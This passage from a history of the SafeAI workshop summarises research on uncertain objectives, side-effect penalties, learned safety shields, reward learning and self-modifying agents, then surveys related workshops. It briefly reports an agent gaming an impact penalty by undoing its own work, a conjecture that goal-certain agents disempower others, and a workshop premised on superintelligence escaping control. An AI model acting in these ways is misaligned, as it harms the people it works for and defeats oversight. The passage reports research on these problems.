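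He proposed making the objective uncertain instead. One version leaves some comparisons open, and he proved that at least two comparisons in the circle must stay open. If only one were open, the others would together determine it. The other version gives each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the circle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 percent. In a circle of n conditions, at least one must therefore have a probability of violation of 1/n or more, which is 25 percent in the example. A system with an uncertain objective could act when one option is clearly better and ask a person when none is.

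A system still has to act when it is uncertain. If hospital software can't rank two patients and waits for a doctor to decide, both patients wait too. If it breaks the tie by combining its probabilities and values into one score, it has an objective function again. Eckersley conceded that none of the options, such as waiting, asking or choosing at random, was ideal, and that any rule would sometimes violate the conditions, but he argued that the violations would at least not systematically favour one objective over the others. His theorems are a good reason not to be confident in any one ranking, but they don't show that a system can act without one.

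He also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of goals.

### Penalizing side effects

Eckersley's examples involve conflicting objectives. A more common fault is a goal that leaves something out, as with the robot and the vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed such negative side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They noted that the world is already fairly well suited to human preferences, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. This suggests giving agents a general reason to leave things alone.

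Side effects came up repeatedly at SafeAI. Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein presented a paper on them in 2019, and Saisubramanian gave an invited talk in 2021. The 2021 programme, as listed by Espinoza and colleagues, also had a poster on experiments in SafeLife, a test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), SafeLife measures side effects by averaging the state of the world over a series of steps after the agent has finished.

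Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined the most popular remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for impact from the reward:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world, R_spec is the reward the designer specified, and b is the baseline, the state the world would be in under some safe default policy. The function d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

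One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. The agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. Suppose this earns 10 points, the baseline is what happens if the agent does nothing, and the penalty is 1 point for every step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. With eight steps left, an agent that saves the vase and stops gets 10 − 8 = 2 points. If it puts the vase back after two steps and lets it fall, it gets 10 − 2 = 8 points, so the penalty gives it an incentive to undo its own work.

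A different baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing from the previous step onward. But an agent should sometimes undo the effects of its actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind would knock over a vase if the door stayed open. With the new baseline, the agent loses points for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't restore them, so the agent has no reason to close it. Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway.

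Choosing how to measure impact is just as hard. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Changing λ, the weight on the penalty, doesn't solve this, because the plant stays shut if λ is high and may release poison if λ is low. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the safe range can be so narrow that they miss it.

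This is a basic problem for the method, since the penalty was supposed to spare designers from listing everything that matters, and they have to put values back in to tell oxygen from poison. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, so someone has to choose those goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried it in SafeLife with just one extra goal.

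Lindner and colleagues still considered impact penalties promising. They suggested that, instead of subtracting a large penalty, the system could treat it as a sign that it should ask the designer. This avoids much of the problem, because a crude measure of impact may be good enough to decide when to ask.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Another approach leaves the goal alone and checks each action before the agent carries it out. Such a check is called a shield. Earlier shields needed either a hand-built model of the environment or access to the program that simulates it, and engineers often have neither. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, the paper that won SafeAI's 2022 award, had the agent learn the model itself. They called the method latent shielding, because the shield works on the compressed, or latent, description of the world that the agent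 has learned. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes. At each step, the environment reports whether the agent has broken a safety rule.
2. A neural network learns to compress what the agent observes and to predict the next state, the reward and whether a state is unsafe. The last prediction was new.
3. The agent practises inside this learned model, which reduces the number of real mistakes.
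4. Before each real action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 possible futures, looking two to six steps ahead.
5. If too many of them contain an unsafe state, the shield blocks the action and tries others. If it finds no safe action, it picks one at random.
6. The agent gets a negative reward whenever it breaks a rule or the shield steps in, so it learns to need the shield less.

The team switched the shield on gradually because an untrained model might label every state unsafe, and the agent would then never explore enough to correct the model. In one test environment, agents with a gradual start collected more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents that had the shield from the beginning.

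The first test environment was a grid world, where the agent saw only images and had to reach targets while avoiding red squares. The grid was either fixed or randomly generated. In the second, a car had to drive as close as possible to a cliff edge without going over, while its controls stuck 10 or 50 percent of the time. The table compares latent shielding with the same type of agent without a shield, and with an earlier shield that could look ahead in the real simulator. Each figure is an average over five trained agents.

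| Environment | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | Reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Random grids | Reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |
| | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% | Reward | 10.76 | 8.57 | 10.50 |
| | Violations per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
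| Cliff, controls stick 50% | Reward | 6.63 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| | Violations per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Latent shielding cut violations in the grid world by a factor of 7.5. It also increased reward there, although on random grids the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On the easier cliff, it reduced reward somewhat and prevented no falls, since the unshielded car never fell off in testing.

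The training figures are less encouraging. On random grids, the shielded agents broke the rule about 14,000 times while learning, only 8 percent fewer than the unshielded ones. He and colleagues accept this as unavoidable without prior training, because the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but not in a real car. The shield also lacks the formal guarantees of earlier shields because it depends on the accuracy of a learned model. Someone still has to write the safety rule, though "don't enter red squares" is much easier to specify than everything that matters.

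### Learning goals from several teachers

Designers who can't write down a goal can try to have a system learn it from people's choices. In a common method, a person sees two examples of a system's behaviour and says which is better, and an algorithm infers a reward function from many such answers. In practice many people answer, some more carefully than others, but the usual algorithms treat them as one teacher. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) asked in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* whether it would be better to choose which teacher to ask.

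They assumed that a teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(i) − R(j))))

R is the true reward and β measures how rational the teacher is. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better item.

The most rational teacher is not always the best one to ask, because a teacher's mistakes carry information about how much better one option is than another. Suppose one restaurant is better than another by half a point. A teacher with β = 1 will choose it 62 percent of the time, or 88 percent of the time if the gap is two points. A perfectly rational teacher chooses the better restaurant every time in both cases, so the answers show which is better but not by how much.

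Barnett and colleagues' algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each pair of items, it calculates which teacher's answer should reduce its error most, asks that teacher and updates the distribution. They proved that the estimate converges to the true reward function as the number of questions grows, if every β is positive and finite.

They then tested it on simulated restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. In each of 100 runs, the algorithm asked 100 questions, choosing among 21 simulated teachers with β from 0 to 4. It learned the reward function more accurately than three simpler rules: always asking the most rational teacher, choosing one at random, and always asking the one with β = 1. It tended to ask the more rational teachers first, to find out which features were good or bad, and the less rational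 ones later, to find out how much each feature mattered.

No real person took part, and the algorithm was given every teacher's β in advance. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that all teachers want the same thing and make mistakes only at random. These assumptions matter more than the simple setting. If half the teachers love spicy food and half hate it, the algorithm will receive inconsistent answers and may infer that spiciness hardly matters. Eckersley had warned about this kind of misreading in 2019, noting that learning systems treat a person who can't choose as ignorant or indifferent, when the person may be torn between objectives that can't be traded off. Freedman continued the research in *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023).

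### Agents that can change themselves

Even a well-chosen goal might not last if an agent can alter its own program. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that this ability is harmless in a perfectly rational agent, which would never make a change that would be worse by its current goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020), presented at the 2021 workshop, examines what happens when the agent is slightly less than perfectly rational.

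The agent can replace its decision rule at every step. It receives between 0 and 1 units of utility per step. A unit received one step later is worth γ units now, where γ is less than 1, so the agent can expect at most 1/(1 − γ) units in total. Changing itself has no direct effect on the world, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes such changes. At the start, its choices fall short of the best possible by at most a small amount ε.

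Tětek and colleagues proved that after t steps the expected loss, measured from that time on, can be as large as

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so a large loss in the distant future can amount to only a small error today. The agent may therefore modify itself in a way that makes it perform badly later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, the most the agent could have gained.

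By contrast, if the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or too strong a preference for early rewards, the limit on its loss stays the same over time. For example, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2 with the same γ. Such an agent never adopts a change that it judges to be worse by its own nearly correct standards.

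The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't predict that real agents will decay. It also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues took their result as a reason for more research on how to do so. If the agent discounts the future because its designers care less about later years, they lose no more than ε by their own standards. The result is worrying if they care about the long term and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable, which Tětek and colleagues thought likely.

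### Existential risk and cooperation

Much of the work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, has assumed machines at least as capable as people. Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen questioned that assumption in a poster at the 2022 edition and published a longer version that August. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle, though it may not be one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

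They described several ways existing AI could contribute to known dangers. Recommendation systems that favour anger-provoking content can polarize the public and spread false information, which makes it harder to respond to a pandemic or climate change. Competition between states over AI can divert money and attention from other threats, weaken safety precautions and raise the risk of nuclear war. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if nobody died.

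Each route is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate how likely any of them was. They also set aside most of the ways AI might reduce the same risks, so their paper can't show whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The paper gives people who study present harms and people who study extinction a reason to read each other's work. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related argument that governments will have to regulate both kinds of risk and should deal with them together.

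The 2023 edition in Washington had the best-known speakers on these subjects. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the paper on several teachers, discussed artificial general intelligence and alignment on a panel with Song-Chun Zhu, who worked at Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Beijing institute BIGAI. According to SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices*, Mark Nitzberg was to moderate. Pedroza and colleagues' summary of the edition includes the panel's title but not what the speakers said. The abstract of another talk by Russell, in Bay Area Science's *Ethical AI Decision-making*, calls for the field to move away from systems that optimize arbitrary objectives and towards systems that will in fact benefit people.

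Vincent Conitzer, of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, gave an invited talk called "Foundations of Cooperative AI". The summary again gives only the title. Cooperative AI is the study of how agents with different goals can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. At SafeAI the year before, Peter Barnett and John Burden had presented a poster on reinforcement learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other.

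## Sister workshops, influence and the years after 2023

Researchers could also present this mix of work at two other regular workshops, both of which SafeAI's website listed as related. AISafety was part of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which covers the whole field, as AAAI does. WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, is part of SAFECOMP, a European conference on computer safety, reliability and security.

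### AISafety and WAISE

AISafety, a yearly workshop very similar to SafeAI, first met in Macao in August 2019, about six months after SafeAI's Honolulu workshop. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists eight editors. Four had founded SafeAI, and two more, Chen and Mallah, became organizers for SafeAI's next edition. The other two, Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Freddy Lecue of Thales, never organized SafeAI.

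The same eight people ran SafeAI in 2020 and 2021 and edited *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020). *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was edited by SafeAI's February 2022 organizers, except Ó hÉigeartaigh.

These are the session titles from four AISafety editions:

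| Edition | Session titles |
|---|---|
| Macao, August 11–12, 2019 | Safe Learning; Reinforcement Learning Safety; Safe Autonomous Vehicles; AI Value Alignment, Ethics and Bias |
| Yokohama, 2020 edition, dated January 2021 | Adversarial Machine Learning; AI Safety Landscape; Safe and Value-Aligned Learning in Decision Making; DNN Testing and Runtime Monitoring |
| Vienna, July 24–25, 2022 | AI Ethics: Fairness, Bias, and Accountability; Safety Assessment of AI-enabled systems; Machine Learning for Safety-critical AI; ML Robustness, Criticality and Uncertainty; AI Robustness, Generative Models and Adversarial Learning; AI Accuracy, Diversity, Causality and Optimization |
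| Jeju, August 4, 2024 | AI Safety Assessment: Validation Methods and Techniques; AI Robustness: Adversarial Learning and Security/Privacy; Safety of Generative AI: OoD and Human vs Machine Generative Detection; AI Robustness: Resilience to Noise and Soft Errors |

DNN stands for deep neural network. Apart from the session on the AI Safety Landscape, a joint project of the two workshops, most of these titles could have come from a SafeAI programme. The topics also changed in a similar way to SafeAI's. Value alignment appears in the titles for 2019 and 2020 but not in those for 2022 and 2024, when most of the programme was about assessment and robustness.

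The group stayed together for the 2024 edition, after SafeAI's last meeting. All eight members of SafeAI's 2023 organizing and steering committees co-wrote *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) with Espinoza and Fabio Arnez of CEA LIST. Arnez kept the French institute represented after Pedroza's move to the engineering software company Ansys. The 2024 workshop also kept SafeAI's debate format. About 15 of its 41 program committee members came from companies such as Audi, BMW, Huawei, NVIDIA and Thales, close to the industry share on SafeAI's last committee.

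But AISafety was much smaller. It received 11 submissions and accepted eight, while SafeAI had received 48 the year before. There were almost four committee members for every paper submitted. In their call for papers, the organizers limited remote presentations to special cases, which may have kept some authors away.

The organizers announced a particular focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight accepted titles mentions it. They had also added a question about safeguarding generative AI and large language models. One session covered this subject, with two papers on detecting text unlike a model's training data and recognizing text written by AI. Both keynotes continued the industrial strand of SafeAI. Konstantin Dmitriev explained aviation rules and worked through a certification example, and Loïc Cantat presented the findings of Confiance.ai, the French programme that SafeAI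 had hosted three times.

AISafety is missing from IJCAI's list of 34 workshops for its 2025 conference in Montreal.

WAISE has lasted longer than the other two workshops. It held its eighth edition in Stockholm in September 2025, and SAFECOMP listed a ninth for 2026. If it has met every year, it began in 2018, before either of the others. In 2025 it was the only one of the three on its host conference's programme.

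The host conference affects who attends. The workshops held alongside WAISE at SAFECOMP 2026 included ones on assurance for critical systems, dependable AI in embedded systems and people's overreliance on AI in safety-critical work. A calculation like the one Kläs and colleagues made for a stop-sign detector would suit that audience well, but Eckersley's theorems about population ethics would probably have found few readers there. An AI conference was a better place to bring both kinds of author together. SAFECOMP's workshops do not seem to be more selective than SafeAI, which accepted 57 to 67 percent of submissions. According to *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*, the six workshops that year together accepted 43 of 61, or 70 percent.

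### The AI Safety Landscape

The organizers of SafeAI and AISafety also wanted researchers to agree on an overview of the field. *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) described a project to settle common terms, divide AI safety into subfields, and record the needs, methods and gaps in each. Differences in vocabulary were an obstacle. For example, a machine learning researcher may use "verification" to mean a proof about a network, while an aircraft engineer uses it for all the reviews, analyses and tests that check a product against its requirements.

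The Future of Life Institute had already mapped AI safety research, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York was building a "body of knowledge" for engineers, and DeepMind had divided the subject into specification, robustness and assurance. The organizers hoped to coordinate with these projects and eventually produce a formal body of knowledge of their own.

The first Landscape meeting took place at IJCAI in 2019. The second was at Bloomberg's offices on February 6, 2020, the day before SafeAI met in New York. Participants wanted an interactive online knowledge base that would look different to different users. For example, a regulator and a machine learning engineer could each start from their own questions, and the tool would translate between their terms. Participants also discussed who would moderate it and why anyone would contribute.

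They then went through a draft set of categories and found a good deal to change:

- Policy and governance were missing.
- Ethics might need a category of its own.
- The "Foundations" category might have to be split, with theory in one part and context and risk assessment in the other.
- Runtime monitoring might belong under system architecture, and systems engineering practices under process.
- The draft might also need a place for interaction between machines.

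The most basic disagreement was about whether to include artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those in favour could point out that many of its problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present systems. The case against was that AGI was still hypothetical and some of its problems would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different uses of a map. A researcher choosing a subject for the next ten years needs a map that includes AGI, even if a regulator who has to approve a car next year does not.

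The meeting ended with offers of work from people at more than a dozen organizations, and the organizers planned to release a specification within a couple of months. That summer, Hernández-Orallo (2020) presented the project in *AI Safety Landscape*, a two-page paper at a conference on dependable computing. Its subtitle ran from "short-term specific system engineering" to "long-term artificial general intelligence", so he at least wanted the project to cover both. AISafety's 2020 programme also included a Landscape session.

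The latest trace is probably an October 2021 entry in a directory of standards bodies and consortia. It describes the *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), which was to develop an interactive online "consensus-based knowledge base" covering terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working on them. The entry names none of SafeAI's organizers, but the name and plan closely match theirs. The directory listed the consortium as active at the time.

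### Safety at AAAI without SafeAI

SafeAI did not return to AAAI after the 2023 edition in Washington. It is not on the workshop programme for Vancouver in 2024, AAAI's list for Philadelphia in 2025, or the list for Singapore in 2026 published by AIhub, a science communication site. AAAI announced 49 workshops for Philadelphia, but its numbered list ends at 47.

SafeAI's website still shows the call for the 2023 edition, with no closing notice or explanation. Workshop organizers have to apply to AAAI each year, so SafeAI's absence from the programmes could mean that its organizers did not apply or that AAAI turned them down. For the 2027 conference, for example, AAAI set a proposal deadline of August 28, 2026 and planned to send out decisions four weeks later. Some series last much longer than SafeAI did. A workshop on health intelligence held its tenth edition in Singapore, according to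 *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference* by Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues.

By the time SafeAI stopped, AAAI had begun to ask for safety papers at its main conference. Its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* introduced a track for the 2023 conference, which also hosted the last SafeAI. According to the call, many AI algorithms could not guarantee safety and handled uncertainty poorly, which had been a main concern at SafeAI since 2019. A year later, AAAI widened the subject in its *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI*. AAAI has a special track on AI alignment for its 2027 conference in Montreal.

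Papers in a special track are conference papers and go through a slower review than workshop papers. For the 2024 track, full papers were due on August 15, 2023, and AAAI scheduled the first round of rejections for September 27, six weeks later. SafeAI's whole review in 2022 took 17 days. The need for a peer-reviewed outlet, one of CSER's reasons for taking part in 2019, was therefore less pressing by 2024. But a track is for finished research, and has no obvious place for a one-page talk proposal from a carmaker or a half-hour debate between an aircraft engineer and a philosopher.

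Workshops on safety also continued, but most had a narrower subject. The closest in name was the 2025 Workshop on Datasets and Evaluators of AI Safety, which the data science platform Kaggle, King's College London and the Open Data Institute organized. It covered how to test whether AI models, especially large language models, are safe. In their description for AAAI, the organizers listed alignment, deception, privacy and resistance to attack among the properties to measure, and wrote that no benchmarks could certify how safe a system was. They expected about 100 people. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reported that its president, Peter Mattson, spoke there about standard safety tests. In its account of the day, the consortium concluded that progress on safety depended as much on governance as on technical benchmarks.

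Another 2025 workshop, "Post-Singularity Symbiosis", focused more on long-term risk than SafeAI usually had. Led by Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo, it started from the possibility that superintelligence would emerge soon and escape human control. The organizers argued that most safety research assumes people will stay in control, and asked how humanity could survive and live well if they did not. They invited work on how a superintelligence might reason, how people could still influence it, and how they might adapt. Five years earlier, participants in the Landscape meeting were still debating whether their map of the field should include AGI.

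A workshop on AI governance ran in both 2025 and 2026. The organizers wanted to bring together people who write rules and people who build systems. They also proposed using language models to help draft policies and monitor compliance. The speakers they announced for 2025 included Francesca Rossi of IBM, a member of SafeAI's program committee.

Other workshops dealt with AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. A 2025 workshop on web agents, which operate websites for a user, was based on the premise that these agents lacked the safeguards companies require and that existing benchmarks could not test such safeguards properly. A 2026 workshop was about how people can "trust and control" agentic AI, in the words of its title, through alignment, robustness and verifiability. This comes close to combining SafeAI's two halves for one type of system.

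Other parts of the 2026 programme covered SafeAI's engineering subjects. A practical session introduced participants to an annual competition for neural network verification tools, the kind of tools that König and colleagues had compared in SafeAI's last best paper. The programme also included a tutorial on unfamiliar inputs, a two-day strand that covered testing and formal verification for robots, and a workshop on certified and uncertainty-aware AI in health care. Researchers could have found a suitable audience in Singapore for almost any SafeAI paper, but those working on verification, hospital engineering and alignment would now have been in different sessions.

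Deployable AI, which was on the programme in all three years, was probably the broadest of the later workshops. For 2025, its organizers named fairness, ethics, explainability, privacy and security as the standards deployed models should meet, but did not include safety engineering in their list of topics.

### The other SafeAI

A different workshop now uses the same name. AUAI's *Workshops* (2025) lists a "1st Workshop on Safe AI" at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), held in Rio de Janeiro in July. Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology and Stiven Schwanz Dias of the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer organized the workshop. Neither had organized SafeAI at AAAI, and they made clear that they were not continuing the earlier series by calling their workshop the first.

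The subjects do overlap. The Rio workshop invited papers on uncertainty, robustness, safe reinforcement learning and standards, as well as on how attackers can hijack agents based on language models. The theme of the second edition, due to meet in Amsterdam on August 21, 2026, is AI agents that act over long periods (SafeAI, 2026). Pechenizkiy has four new co-chairs, again none from the AAAI workshop. The first speaker they announced was Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind. Tětek and colleagues had extended his theorem on self-modifying agents at SafeAI in 2021. Unlike the AAAI workshop, this one publishes no proceedings, so authors can submit the same paper elsewhere.

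### Influence

The clearest evidence of influence comes from papers that other researchers tested, such as the one on activation clustering, or that their own authors developed further, such as the 2023 comparison of verification tools. The workshop itself is harder to credit, because some papers were already available before SafeAI. Chen and colleagues' paper on activation clustering came out in 2018, before the first workshop. The papers on self-modifying agents and latent shielding came out in 2020 and 2021, each the year before its authors presented it at SafeAI. Researchers could find and cite all three without knowing of the workshop. Citation counts would not separate the workshop's influence from that of the papers, and a total for the series could depend mostly on a few well-known ones. A citation can also mean that someone tried a method and found it inadequate, as happened with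 activation clustering.

Standards are also weak evidence of the workshop's influence. The aviation group that Gabreau and colleagues described already had a plan of work when its members came to SafeAI, so in that case ideas went from the standards group to the workshop.

Some signs suggest that SafeAI influenced how others organized their meetings. When the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence announced a workshop on AI security and privacy for 2025, SafeAI had not met for two years, but the society named it and AISafety as existing international examples. The society also called for security and privacy to be a design principle and noted that humans were gradually dropping out of automated decision-making. Both ideas appear in the calls for the older workshops.

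The call for a 2024 symposium on trustworthy AI, which AAAI held in Arlington, Virginia, in November, is even closer to SafeAI. It opens with the argument about varying standards and trade-offs that SafeAI's organizers had made since 2019, in nearly the same words. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, but shared authors could explain it as easily as borrowing.
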